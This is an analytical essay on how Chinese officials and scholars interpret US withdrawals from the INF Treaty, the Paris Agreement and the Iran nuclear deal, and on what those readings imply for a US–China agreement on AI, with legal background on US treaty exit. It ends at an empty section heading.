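# How Chinese officials and scholars judge the reliability of US international commitments, and what this means for agreements on AI

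## How the United States enters and leaves agreements, and who speaks for China

Since 2018 the United States has left three prominent agreements, one of them twice. In May 2018 it quit the Iran nuclear deal (formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, or JCPOA), under which Iran had agreed in 2015 to limit its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. In August 2019 it left the INF Treaty, a 1987 US–Soviet ban on ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. It left the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate accord, in November 2020, rejoined in February 2021 and left again in January 2026. China was a party to the Iran deal and the Paris Agreement but never to the INF Treaty. The common Chinese expression for these exits is *tuiqun* (退群), "quitting the group", which comes from online chat groups.

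The US record of entering and leaving agreements matters to anyone who hopes for an agreement between Washington and Beijing on artificial intelligence, because it would have to survive changes of US president. But a Chinese official can call the United States unreliable and also ask for a binding agreement on AI without connecting the two. If only an outside analyst has connected them, the connection remains a guess about Chinese motives.

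### Three forms of agreement

The United States makes international commitments in three forms, defined here as in the Congressional Research Service's *Withdrawal from International Agreements*, a 2018 legal guide from the research arm of Congress. A Senate treaty is an agreement that the president ratifies with the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting. An executive agreement is equally binding in international law, but the president concludes it without that vote, relying on a statute, an earlier treaty or the president's own constitutional powers. The great majority of US international agreements take this form. A political commitment is not legally binding, but a government that abandons one may still face retaliation or damage to its reputation.

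International lawyers use "treaty" for any binding written agreement between states, but in the United States the word usually means an agreement that needs the Senate's consent. The Paris Agreement is therefore a treaty under international law and an executive agreement in US law. A foreign government that asks the United States for a binding agreement can get one on which the Senate never votes.

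Of the three cases, the INF Treaty had the strongest domestic backing. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed it on 8 December 1987, and Voteview's *100th Congress > Senate > Vote 586* records that the Senate consented by 93 votes to 5. The two sides also carried out the treaty, eliminating 2,692 missiles and inspecting each other's sites, according to the U.S. State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)*.

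Barack Obama took the United States into the Paris Agreement by signing an instrument of acceptance, without sending the text to the Senate. His administration called it an executive agreement but did not say publicly which presidential power it relied on. The Senate had consented to the parent treaty, the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), in 1992. The Paris Agreement requires its members to submit a national climate plan every five years but sets no mandatory targets for cutting emissions.

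Nobody signed the Iran nuclear deal. Its text refers to "voluntary measures", and both the Obama and the Trump administrations treated it as a political commitment, as the Congressional Research Service's *Withdrawal from the Iran Nuclear Deal* (2018) explains. However, China and the other members of the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 2231 on 20 July 2015. The resolution endorsed the deal and "calls upon" all states to support it. UN members must carry out the Council's decisions but not its recommendations, and lawyers disagree about whether "calls upon" signals a decision or a recommendation. The International Court of Justice held in 1971 that similar wording in a resolution on South Africa was binding, but it relied on the history of that case and set no general rule. The Congressional Research Service found no clear answer. When Donald Trump left the deal, two academics,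 Leila Sadat and Matthew Bolton, told Newsweek that the United States had probably violated the resolution.

### How a president gets out

International law lets a state leave a binding agreement under the agreement's exit clause or with the consent of the other parties. A notice from the head of state is enough, whatever the state's constitution requires. A state can drop a political commitment at any time.

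The INF Treaty had no end date. Either side could leave on six months' notice if it declared that extraordinary events had jeopardised its "supreme interests", and the president could make that finding without consulting Congress (Congressional Research Service, *U.S. Withdrawal from the INF Treaty*). Trump announced the exit in October 2018, citing a Russian missile that the United States said violated the treaty. The United States gave formal notice in February 2019, and the treaty lapsed that August (Congressional Research Service, *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*).

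Leaving the Paris Agreement took longer. Article 28 bars a party from giving notice during its first three years of membership, and the exit then takes another year. Trump announced the first withdrawal in June 2017 but could not complete it until 4 November 2020, the day after that year's presidential election. The United States rejoined in February 2021, so by the second withdrawal the three-year bar had expired and only the one-year wait remained. Trump's executive order of January 2025 declared the exit effective as soon as the United States gave notice. The United Nations, in its notice *United States of America* (2025), applied Article 28 instead and put the date at 27 January 2026. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program confirms that the exit took effect that day.

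The United States could leave the Iran deal without giving notice. It had provided the promised sanctions relief by revoking executive orders and issuing presidential waivers, which suspended sanctions laws for 120 days to a year at a time. To withdraw, a president needed only to stop renewing the waivers and issue new orders. In May 2018 Trump directed agencies to restore the sanctions over 90 to 180 days.

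None of this needed a vote in Congress. The US Constitution describes how to make a treaty but not how to end one. In the nineteenth century, presidents and Congress generally ended treaties together. Presidents began to do it alone in 1899, and this became normal over the twentieth century, as the Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* (2026) recounts. The best-known test case concerned China. When Jimmy Carter moved US recognition from Taipei to Beijing, he also gave notice ending the 1954 defence treaty with Taiwan. Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued. A district court ruled for them, an appeals court ruled against them, and in 1979 the Supreme Court had the case dismissed without deciding whether Carter could end the treaty alone. This history makes Chinese complaints about presidents who leave treaties a little awkward, because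 Beijing had demanded that the US end this one.

Congress has since tried to make it harder for presidents to leave treaties. In 2019 it required 120 days' notice before any exit from the Open Skies Treaty, which allows unarmed surveillance flights over its members' territory. The Trump administration left without giving that notice, and the U.S. Justice Department's *Congressionally Mandated Notice Period for Withdrawing from the Open Skies Treaty* (2020) declared the requirement unconstitutional. In 2023 Congress went further and forbade the president to leave the North Atlantic Treaty, which created NATO, without the consent of the Senate or an act of Congress. The 2023 law was apparently the first of its kind, and a court that accepted the Justice Department's reasoning would have to strike it down.

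Some scholars think it is wrong for a president to withdraw from agreements unilaterally. *Can a President Unilaterally Withdraw—and Rejoin—the UN Climate Treaty?* (Nevitt and Patel, 2026) describes the "mirror image rule" of Harold Koh, a former State Department legal adviser, under which leaving an agreement would require the same approval as joining it. No court has adopted this rule. Just Security's *Legal and Practical Implications of the U.S. Withdrawal* summarises the mainstream position that the president may withdraw unilaterally if international law permits the exit and neither the Senate nor Congress has set limits on it. Congress had set no such limit on leaving the INF Treaty, the Paris Agreement or the Iran deal.

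Rejoining an agreement is nearly as easy as leaving it. Joe Biden signed the document to rejoin the Paris Agreement on the day he took office, and US membership resumed 30 days later. The United States is now due to leave the UNFCCC as well, in February 2027, according to another United Nations notice also titled *United States of America* (2026). Nevitt and Patel calculate that a president who takes office in 2029 could rejoin both agreements within 120 days, probably by relying on the Senate's 1992 vote. The table covers the three main cases and the UNFCCC. Its Paris dates come from the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Withdrawal from the Paris Agreement* (2025).

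| Agreement | Form in US law | US entry | Exit announced | Formal notice | Exit effective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty | Senate treaty | 1 June 1988 | 20 October 2018 | 2 February 2019 | 2 August 2019 |
| Iran nuclear deal | Political commitment | July 2015; sanctions relief from 16 January 2016 | 8 May 2018 | None required | 8 May 2018; sanctions back within 180 days |
| Paris Agreement, first time | Executive agreement | 3 September 2016; in force 4 November 2016 | 1 June 2017 | 4 November 2019 | 4 November 2020 |
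| Paris Agreement, second time | Executive agreement | 19 February 2021 | 20 January 2025 | 27 January 2025 | 27 January 2026 |
| UNFCCC | Senate treaty | Ratified 1992; in force 1994 | 7 January 2026 | 27 February 2026 | Due 27 February 2027 |

### Credible commitment

Suppose a buyer promises to purchase a house in three months. That promise alone gives the seller little reason to turn other buyers away. If the buyer puts down a deposit of a tenth of the price and loses it by backing out, the seller can rely on the promise. The deposit makes it a credible commitment, which is a promise that others believe because breaking it would be difficult or would hurt whoever made it.

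Senate consent does little to keep a later president from leaving a treaty. Two-thirds of the Senate is hard to assemble, so a vote of 93 to 5 shows the other side that support was broad at the time. But the work of winning that vote falls to the president who seeks it, and a later president loses nothing from it by withdrawing. Notice periods give the other side some time. The main harms to the United States from leaving come from what the other party stops doing, the anger of allies, and the terms the next negotiating partner demands. Bolton, the political scientist in Newsweek's report, made this last point about Iran, saying that a country that ignores the norm of keeping its word makes its own diplomacy harder. Nevitt and Patel conclude that neither allies nor adversaries can rely on US commitments that may lapse with each administration.

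That is a fair reading of the Paris record, but it fits the other two cases less well. A state that uses an exit clause does not legally breach the agreement, because the clause is part of it. Washington said it was leaving the INF Treaty because Russia had violated it for years, which Russia denied. The U.S. Department of Defense's *U.S. Withdraws From Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (2019) quotes a NATO statement fully supporting the decision. In Iran's case, international inspectors had confirmed at least ten times that Iran was complying, and the remaining parties, including China, wanted the United States to stay. All three cases can be cited as evidence that US promises are short-lived, but the charge that Washington abandons partners who keep their commitments rests mainly on Iran.

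### Who speaks for China

"China says" can refer to a statement in the name of the government or a newspaper column by a retired colonel. The standard guide to how much authority such sources carry is a ranking of leaders and official texts in *China's Forbearance Has Limits* (Godwin and Miller 2013), a study for the US National Defense University of how Beijing signals in crises. Among leaders, the Communist Party's general secretary and the state president and premier rank highest, followed by the rest of the Politburo, ministers, and provincial chiefs. Among official texts, a statement in the name of the government ranks highest, followed by a foreign ministry statement and then a statement by the ministry's spokesperson. Answers at the ministry's regular press briefings, where foreign readers most often encounter Chinese policy, rank last. They are still official but may only put a position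 on record. Godwin and Miller designed the ranking to detect threats of force, and it does not include white papers. These long policy documents belong near the top because the State Council (China's cabinet) publishes them through its information office. They are also more informative than briefing answers because officials draft them carefully and give reasons.

*People's Daily* is the only newspaper that speaks for the party's Central Committee, and it does so only in certain formats. Its editorials carry the most authority, followed by articles by an unnamed "commentator". Some other bylines carry weight without clearly speaking for the paper. One is Zhong Sheng, a pseudonym that sounds like "voice of China". It marks important commentary on foreign affairs, according to The China Project's *People’s Daily attacks ‘arrogant’ America, dials up rhetoric* (2019). The army's newspaper, *Liberation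 Army Daily*, is at least one step further from the Central Committee, as is the state news agency Xinhua, except when it transmits a text that it labels as authorised. Foreign reporters often treat the *Global Times*, a tabloid under *People's Daily*, as more authoritative than this ranking justifies. For example, Morris (2017), in *Editorial Signals China Won’t Back North Korean Aggression*, reported that observers had taken one of its editorials as a signal from the leadership.

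An authoritative text is good evidence of what the leadership wants readers to hear, but not necessarily of what it believes, and the intended readers are often foreigners. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, found that Zhong Sheng columns on tariffs in 2025 cited American voices to sway debate inside the United States. *Political Discourse, Debate, and Decisionmaking in the Chinese Communist Party* (Wang 2025), a study for the US research organisation RAND, describes *biaotai*, a practice in which officials show loyalty by repeating the leadership's set phrases word for word. Fifty officials who call Washington untrustworthy in identical terms may therefore amount to one piece of evidence. A change in the wording is more informative. Miller, Godwin's co-author, has argued that close reading of official media for such shifts still works despite all the changes in the Chinese press.

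It is harder to tell how far experts' writing reflects official views. Researchers at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a large think tank attached to the Ministry of State Security, publish under their own names, as do university professors, and neither group speaks for the government. Yet Wang shows that party leaders commission research from official academies and party schools, and that the real arguments take place in an internal system of restricted documents (*neibu*), while propaganda departments police what appears in public. A published article by a CICIR researcher may therefore echo advice that leaders have read, or it may leave out franker views that were sent to them internally. Outsiders usually cannot tell which. It is also becoming harder to find out, because foreign access to archives and policy institutions has shrunk under Xi Jinping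 and a 2021 data law restricts what data may leave the country.

Interviews that Chinese experts give to foreigners carry a further bias. According to testimony published by the Foreign Policy Research Institute (2011), propaganda authorities coordinate with the Chinese experts who talk most to foreign media. The testimony advises readers to ask what Beijing wants whenever the message abroad differs from the message at home. In *Chinese Attitudes Toward the U.S. Withdrawal From the Paris Climate Accords*, Swaine (2017) addressed the problem by sorting Chinese comments into authoritative and non-authoritative before comparing them.

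Censorship also restricts some opinions more than others. Scholars in China can safely write that the United States breaks its promises, and such articles are even welcome, so one more is weak evidence of what its author believes. When a Chinese scholar argues in print that some US commitments do hold, or that Beijing has helped to weaken an agreement, the argument deserves more weight because the scholar has no official approval to gain by making it. Chinese scholars at foreign universities can publish such views without going through a mainland editor, but they write for foreign readers and are generally further removed from the people who draft Beijing's negotiating positions. Some also have families or research access in China to protect.

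## Chinese readings of the US exit from the INF Treaty

China was never a party to the INF Treaty, so it lost no rights when the United States left. Its foreign ministry still protested at each stage, from Donald Trump's announcement in October 2018 to the treaty's end in August 2019. Officials first objected that Washington was blaming China for the exit, that it wanted China in a replacement treaty, and that it might soon put new missiles within range of Chinese territory; the charge that the United States ignores its commitments came later.

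### The official line

When Trump announced the exit on Saturday 20 October 2018, he said the United States would have to develop the banned missiles unless Russia and China both stopped developing theirs. On Monday 22 October, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Hua Chunying replied that it was "completely wrong to link the US withdrawal from the treaty to China", according to Xinhua's *China urges relevant countries to resolve INF Treaty disputes through dialogue, consultation* (2018). Trump then said China should be in the treaty too. Hua answered on 23 October that China would "never accept any form of blackmail", as reported in The Times of Israel's *China rejects US ‘blackmail’ over nixed nuclear treaty*.

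China was equally firm about staying out of any wider treaty. On 5 November Hua said that the INF Treaty was a bilateral agreement between Russia and the United States and that China opposed making it multilateral (CGTN, *China against multilateralization of the INF treaty*, 2018). Her colleague Geng Shuang repeated this on 2 February 2019, after the United States had confirmed its withdrawal. He said the urgent task was to uphold the existing treaty "rather than have a new one" (CGTN, *China opposes U.S. withdrawal from INF treaty*). Two weeks later the German chancellor, Angela Merkel, asked China to take part, and Yang Jiechi, a member of the Politburo, publicly refused at the Munich Security Conference. His reason was that China develops its forces "strictly according to its defensive needs" (quoted in Tosaki, *Nuclear arms control in a post-INF Treaty period*, 2019). The refusal to join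 is the most authoritative part of the Chinese position because of Yang's rank.

China's wording had hardened by the summer. In February Geng had said that China "regrets" the decision, but on 2 August 2019, the day the treaty lapsed, Hua said that China "deeply regrets and firmly opposes" it and called the exit another negative move by a country that "ignores its international commitment". Li Song, China's disarmament ambassador, used nearly the same words in Geneva four days later, according to CGTN's *Chinese envoy deeply regrets, firmly opposes U.S. withdrawal from INF Treaty* (2019). The change since February suggests that the ministry had decided to make broken US commitments part of its case.

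Hua's sharpest words about US reliability that day concerned trade. Trump had just announced new tariffs on $300 billion of Chinese goods, although by Hua's account he had agreed with Xi Jinping in Osaka a few weeks earlier to restart trade talks without new tariffs. She said this showed "how flip-flopping the US can be" and that Washington had to prove it was "still a trust-worthy partner in negotiations" (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Hua Chunying's Regular Press Conference on August 2, 2019*). She was talking about a promise to China itself and did not mention the INF Treaty in these remarks.

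Fu Cong, who ran the ministry's arms control department, gave the fullest official account on 6 August, published as *Briefing by Mr. FU Cong* (2019). Fu called the exit "another withdrawal from the international obligations". When a reporter asked about the Iran nuclear deal, he also cited US withdrawal from the Paris Agreement and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, a 1972 US–Soviet limit on missile defences that the United States left in 2002. He dismissed both reasons the United States gave for leaving the INF Treaty, that Russia had cheated and that the treaty did not bind China, as "pure pretexts". His evidence was that the United States was already planning to test a new missile before the end of the month. He would not say whether Russia had cheated. He said that each side had accused the other and that such disputes should be settled by negotiation.

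### What Chinese analysts concluded

In an interview, *U.S. Decision to Withdraw from the INF Treaty is more about China* (2018), Tong Zhao, a nuclear policy scholar then at the Carnegie–Tsinghua Center in Beijing, described how Chinese experts reacted to the US exit. Many inferred from US officials' explanations that the decision was "more about China than about Russia". They concluded that Washington wanted a full military competition with China badly enough to leave a treaty and accept the diplomatic damage. Zhao agreed with his interviewer that this intention worried Beijing more than the missiles did. The experts' conclusion also bears on credible commitment, because it implies that the diplomatic damage from leaving was not enough to keep the United States in the treaty.

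Fu Mengzi, a deputy director of the state think tank CICIR, similarly told Kristin Huang of the *South China Morning Post* that Washington was gearing up for a long strategic battle with Beijing. Liang Yebin of the Pangoal Institution, a Beijing think tank, said the US left because the treaty did not cover China and because Trump wanted smaller and more modern nuclear weapons. *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, reposted the article that quoted Liang, according to *Assuring Nuclear (In)stability*, a survey of Chinese commentary (Sautin 2019).

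Sautin thinks that China played only a marginal part in the US decision and that the main cause was frustration with repeated Russian violations, which had also troubled the two previous administrations. Zhao gives more weight to an old concern in Washington that the treaty kept the United States from matching China's missiles. Which explanation is right affects any judgement of US reliability. The United States either ended a treaty that Russia had already broken or dropped one because a third country had made it inconvenient, in which case a future partner could expect the same. The Chinese commentators mostly did not address this question. Like Fu Cong, they reported that Moscow and Washington accused each other and did not try to establish who was right.

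Chinese experts wrote much more about where new US missiles might go. Zhao said they feared that the United States would quickly convert air- and sea-launched missiles for use on land and place them in large numbers on Guam. In the longer run it would need allies such as Japan or South Korea to host them, which gave it a reason to exaggerate the threat from China. Zhou Bo of Tsinghua University was calmer. In *America Starts an Arms Race*, Zhou (2018) recalled China's "stormy response" when South Korea accepted a US missile defence system called THAAD. He judged a deployment in Asia unlikely and advised Tokyo to think twice about hosting one. He did accuse Washington of breaking a promise, but it was one about Taiwan, broken when the United States let the island's president, Lee Teng-hui, make a private visit in 1995.

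Other writers treated the exit as part of a pattern. Zhang Junshe, a researcher at a Chinese navy institute, grouped it with Trump's departures from the Paris Agreement, the Iran deal, the Trans-Pacific Partnership (a trade pact) and the Universal Postal Union. In an interview published as Liu (2018), *Trump's INF Treaty withdrawal is 'Making America Worse'*, Zhang argued that the exits damaged US influence and reputation. He advised Beijing to speed up its own military development, which would protect China whether or not the United States kept its promises.

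Gao Fei, vice-president of China Foreign Affairs University, which trains Chinese diplomats, came closest to making future agreements conditional on the US record. *Scrapping of treaty makes future of world uncertain* (Gao, 2019) says that China would cooperate internationally only if every participant behaved responsibly, and that any agreement is "meaningless" if its members break international rules and leave when it suits them. Gao dated the pattern to January 2017, when Trump took office, so he was criticising one administration, not the American system of government. He was writing in *China Daily*, an English-language state newspaper, to defend China's refusal to join the treaty. His article shows that Chinese writers could make this argument in 2019, but not that officials relied on it.

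### A treaty that restrained only the others

For three decades the INF Treaty barred the United States and Russia from building a class of missiles that China was free to build, and China built many of them. Tosaki cites a February 2019 estimate by the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, that China had more than 2,000 missiles and that the treaty would have banned about 95% of them if China had been a member. The DF-21 could reach Japan, and the DF-26 could reach Guam. Zhou called China's short- and intermediate-range missiles "indispensable" to its balance with the other major powers. In *Why China Is Worried About the End of the INF Treaty* (2018), Zhao wrote that earlier arms control agreements had constrained Washington and Moscow while China built up its forces without such rules.

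China therefore had a strong military reason to want the treaty to survive and an equally strong one to stay out of it, and its official position called for both. A government in that position would have protested against the US exit even if it fully trusted American promises, so the protest alone is poor evidence of what Beijing thinks about US reliability.

When reporters put the charge of hypocrisy to Fu Cong, he replied that if most of China's missiles were of intermediate range, they could not reach the American homeland, while the United States had thousands of nuclear missiles of intercontinental range. He also said that China kept its missiles on its own territory, whereas the United States was talking about placing missiles in other countries near China, and that the United States had far superior sea- and air-launched weapons in the region, which the INF Treaty never covered. These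 arguments explain why China might reasonably refuse to give up its land-based missiles, but they do not address the concerns of Japan or of US forces on Guam, which were well within range, or whether the United States can be trusted to stay in an agreement.

There is little sign that Washington explored terms on which China might join. Gregory Kulacki of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a US research and advocacy group, wrote in February 2019 that nothing indicated the two governments had discussed what the United States would offer in return. He expected China to ask for talks at the Conference on Disarmament, the negotiating forum in Geneva, and for limits on most or all of the countries that had such missiles. Both conditions concern which countries take part, and neither addresses withdrawal.

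### Older doubts and the ABM precedent

Chinese distrust of arms control is much older than the US exits. In 1964, after its first nuclear test, the Chinese government called the previous year's Partial Test Ban Treaty a "big fraud" meant to protect the existing nuclear powers' monopoly. Deng Xiaoping told the UN General Assembly in 1974 that agreements between the two superpowers were "only a facade and a deception". The United States had not yet left any of these agreements, and China's complaint was that powerful countries wrote them to suit themselves.

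The same idea shaped how Chinese experts saw the US announcement in 2018 that it would leave the INF Treaty, which, according to Zhao, did not surprise them. He often heard in Beijing that the big powers only pay lip service to arms control and that both Russia and the United States had long been secretly preparing a way out of the treaty. This judgement is more sweeping than the official one but less anti-American, because it puts Moscow, China's partner, in the same category as Washington. That makes it more believable as a report of what experts think. The exit confirmed this view for people who already held it, so it cannot have been the source of their distrust.

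In *The US Should Stay in the INF Treaty*, Wu Zurong (2018), a researcher at the China Foundation for International Studies, also blamed both powers. Wu wrote that years of mutual accusations had come before the US departure from the ABM Treaty in June 2002, that the same kind of dispute was now ending the INF Treaty, and that New START, the last large US–Russian nuclear treaty, might be next. Wu contrasted Trump's plans with Barack Obama's stated goal of a world without nuclear weapons. This contrast suggests that a US commitment could weaken with a change of president, though Wu described the shift as a bad policy choice and drew no general rule from it.

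The US exit from the ABM Treaty threatened China more directly than it threatened Russia. China had only a small number of long-range missiles, so a US shield that Russia could overwhelm might stop most of them, as the Japanese defence ministry's research institute, NIDS, pointed out at the time. Yet the George W. Bush administration softened China's reaction. Bush telephoned President Jiang Zemin a few hours before announcing the exit on 13 December 2001 and proposed a strategic dialogue, and a senior US arms control official flew to Beijing within days. The Arms Control Association, a US group, judged that the call helped reassure Beijing and let it appear to have a place among the great powers. In 2018, by contrast, Trump named China as one of the reasons for leaving the INF Treaty. How strongly Beijing objects when the US leaves a treaty seems to depend partly on how Washington treats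 China in the process.

China still objects to the US withdrawal. In November 2025 the State Council Information Office published *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*, the government's first white paper on arms control in 20 years. It states that "a certain country" withdrew from the ABM and INF treaties and thereby damaged trust between the major powers. A note gives the treaties' full names, which makes it easy to identify the country as the United States. A defence white paper of July 2019 was vaguer. It said that arms control had "suffered setbacks" and that the Iranian nuclear issue had taken "an unexpected turn". The Federation of American Scientists' *New Chinese White Paper Subtly Criticizes Trump’s Approach to Arms Control* interpreted these phrases as veiled criticism of Washington.

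The 2025 white paper also criticizes the United States for placing ground-based intermediate-range missiles in the Asia-Pacific, which Fu Cong had warned against in 2019. It describes China's nuclear policy as the most "stable, consistent and predictable" of any nuclear power, an obvious contrast with the United States. The white paper covers artificial intelligence too, but its opening survey of world security discusses the US withdrawals and the lack of rules for new technologies in separate paragraphs and does not connect them.

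### New START and the call for three-way talks

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. Wu had expected its renewal to be extremely difficult, but Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin extended it in February 2021, two days before it was due to expire. The treaty allowed only one extension, of five years. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, but the United States never withdrew, and the treaty expired in February 2026 with nothing to replace it.

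China had ruled out joining a successor treaty long before. At the 2019 briefing, Fu Cong said that China had "no interest" in nuclear reduction talks with the United States and Russia, and he confirmed that this included any treaty following New START. His reason was the "huge gap" between the arsenals, and he noted that Britain and France took the same position. At the same briefing he listed the agreements that Washington had abandoned, but he did not give that record as a reason for China to stay out of a treaty.

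China's official answer has changed little since. After Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, Trump called for three-way arms control negotiations, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Trump calls for trilateral U.S.-Russia-China negotiations after Xi visit* (2026). On 15 October, the Chinese embassy in Washington said arms control talks with the United States were possible if Washington created the right conditions and respected China's key interests, the Russian agency Sputnik reported. The next day, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said the US demand that China join disarmament talks was unrealistic, according to the Russian news site Lenta.ru. She also said the United States should first meet its own special and primary responsibility to disarm, the Chinese state broadcaster CRI reported.

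Beijing has been more willing to discuss smaller steps. By December 2026, China, Russia and the United States had agreed to talks on reducing nuclear risks (Arms Control Association, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*, 2026). Risk-reduction measures, which can include hotlines and advance notice of missile launches, do not require China to cut any weapons. Rust (2025), in *Could China's New Nuclear Weapons Signal a New Era of Arms Control?*, had considered them the most likely starting point. He drew on the Chinese scholar Wu Riqiang, who argues that a country with a small arsenal protects it through secrecy and can be more open once it is confident that enough weapons would survive an attack. On this account, China's interest in arms control grows with its own strength, regardless of what the United States has done with earlier treaties.

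In *View From Beijing*, Zhao (2020) advised Washington that serious talks would need US limits on weapons in which it leads, acceptance that each country can destroy the other, some answer to Chinese fears about missile defence, and Xi's personal support. Zhao did not list a guarantee against US withdrawal among these requirements.

### What the Senate's consent was worth

The INF Treaty had Senate approval, the strongest form the US system offers, but Hua, Fu, Wu, Zhou and Gao did not mention the Senate. Fu's list of abandoned obligations did not distinguish between two Senate-approved treaties (INF and ABM), an executive agreement (Paris) and a political commitment (Iran). An outside analyst could infer that a Senate vote would do little to reassure Beijing about a future agreement. No Chinese source cited here draws that conclusion, and their silence about the Senate is weak evidence for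 it, because a spokesperson answering questions about missiles has no particular reason to discuss the US Constitution.

The record of Senate treaties is also more mixed than Fu's list implies. Trump left the INF Treaty but stayed in New START, which remained in force for its full fifteen years under three US presidents. Getting a new treaty approved may be harder than keeping an existing one. Analysts writing for the Carnegie Endowment (January 2019) predicted that the end of the INF Treaty would probably prevent the Senate from approving any new nuclear arms treaty for the foreseeable future.

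Beijing still wants arms control commitments to be legally binding, at least for other countries. In its 2025 white paper, which records two US withdrawals from legally binding treaties, the government called on the states with the largest arsenals to make deep cuts in a "verifiable, irreversible and legally-binding manner". The passage does not explain why cuts should be irreversible, but the INF case suggests one advantage. When the treaty lapsed, it no longer barred either side from building new missiles, but the 2,692 they had destroyed were still gone.

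## Chinese readings of the US exit from the Iran nuclear deal

China helped negotiate the Iran nuclear deal, which limited Iran's nuclear programme in exchange for relief from sanctions. The other participants were Iran, the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union. The US exit in May 2018 affected China more directly than the end of the INF Treaty, which China had not helped negotiate.

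The deal's enforcement procedure, which diplomats called "snapback", was itself later disputed. A participant that accused Iran of breaking the deal could complain to a joint commission and then to the UN Security Council. The old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so one Western power could bring the sanctions back and China could not stop it. Snapback worked only against Iran, whose remedy for a US violation was to stop keeping its own commitments.

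### From regret to blame

China's first reaction was mild. On 9 May 2018, foreign ministry spokesperson Geng Shuang said that China "regrets" the US decision and that all parties should carry out the deal in good faith (Iran Watch, *Chinese Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Geng Shuang's at a Press Conference (Excerpts)*, 2018). Asked whether Chinese companies should leave Iran, he said that normal trade would continue. He added that China opposed unilateral sanctions and "long-arm jurisdiction", the usual Chinese term for the United States applying its laws to foreign companies. On 25 May, China met the remaining participants in Vienna to discuss how to continue the deal without the United States (Iran Watch, *China to Continue Committing to Safeguarding and Implementing the JCPOA*, 2018).

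A year later Iran announced that it would stop observing the limit on its stockpile of enriched uranium unless other powers helped it get around the US sanctions. Geng replied that all parties shared responsibility for preserving the deal, according to an AFP report in The Week (2019). The Times of Israel reported that he also praised Iran's "strict implementation" and said the United States had worsened tensions.

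Chinese officials now treat the US exit as the origin of the Iranian nuclear crisis. Fu Cong, China's UN ambassador, told the Security Council in June 2025 that "it is none other than the US that started the Iranian nuclear crisis". He said renewed US sanctions kept Iran from getting the deal's economic benefits, which forced it to cut back its own commitments (Xinhua, 2025). That September, a ministry spokesperson called the exit the "root cause" (CGTN, 2025).

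The order of events supports much of this. Inspectors had repeatedly confirmed Iran's compliance before the US exit, and Iran waited a year before starting to drop the deal's limits. Two American analysts, Flynt Leverett and Hillary Mann Leverett (2018), had predicted in the *China International Strategy Review*, a Peking University publication, that if sanctions took away the deal's small economic rewards, Iran would probably expand its enrichment, and pressure on Washington to bomb Iranian nuclear sites would return.

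However, the US exit does not explain how far Iran expanded its nuclear program. At a UN Security Council meeting in July 2026, France said that Iran had built up more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for about ten nuclear explosives, and that no other state without nuclear weapons had done this. Britain cited more than 60 reports by inspectors on Iran's escalation over six years. China's representative replied that the US exit had triggered the crisis and that Iran should keep its promise not to develop nuclear weapons, but did not mention the stockpile, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Non-proliferation*.

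### The cost to China

The US sanctions also applied to foreign companies, so a Chinese firm that bought Iranian oil risked losing access to US banks and suppliers. The Leveretts reported that Iran asked Chinese oil buyers in May 2018 to keep importing roughly as much as before, but at first could not get that assurance. Chinese companies had already been slow to turn preliminary investment agreements in Iran into contracts. The Leveretts expected them to become even more cautious, because US–China trade talks were going badly and the US government was watching Chinese firms that did business in Iran and depended on American components. In July 2019 the United States imposed sanctions on Zhuhai Zhenrong, a Chinese state-owned oil trader, for buying Iranian crude.

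China could therefore stay in the deal and still be unable to give Iran the trade the deal was supposed to bring. The US exit from the INF Treaty had not affected Chinese companies in this way. As with the INF Treaty, though, Beijing had its own reasons to protest, since it buys Iranian oil and objects to US sanctions on Chinese companies in general.

### The lesson for North Korea

Chinese commentators wrote about US credibility more bluntly than the ministry did. Huanqiu, the Chinese-language edition of the *Global Times*, was already questioning it before the exit. Its *Washington Is Too Self-Indulgent in Destroying the Iran Nuclear Deal* (2017) asked how a new administration could overturn such an important agreement, and said people expected that only in countries with frequent coups. The day after Trump's announcement, Huanqiu's *What America Won't Do after Withdrawing from the Iran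 Nuclear Deal* (2018) returned to the point, saying that America had changed presidents and the agreement no longer counted.

Trump was then preparing to meet Kim Jong Un, and Huanqiu wrote that the exit would leave North Korea even less confident that an agreement with Washington would work, though Pyongyang might not admit it. A Chinese journalist writing as Dr Summer made the same argument in *From dealmaker to deal-breaker*, written in English for the state broadcaster CGTN. Summer called mistrust the basic obstacle to removing nuclear weapons from the Korean peninsula and asked who could be sure Trump would not sign a deal today and abandon it tomorrow.

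The Iran exit did not keep Kim from meeting Trump in Singapore and signing a joint statement with him on 12 June 2018. It may have affected how much North Korea was willing to give up, but neither commentator offered evidence from Pyongyang. They also drew no lesson for China's own negotiations, such as what guarantees to seek, though Summer listed trade relations with China among the arrangements that Trump had upset.

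Huanqiu also argued that the European participants, who all opposed the exit, could not restrain Washington because other countries rarely acted together when the United States put pressure on them. On this view, the exit damaged America's reputation, but not enough to change its behaviour. Chinese experts reached a similar conclusion about the INF Treaty a few months later. If this view is right, a partner that relied on reputation alone to hold the United States to an agreement would have little protection.

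### Can a state leave a deal and still enforce it?

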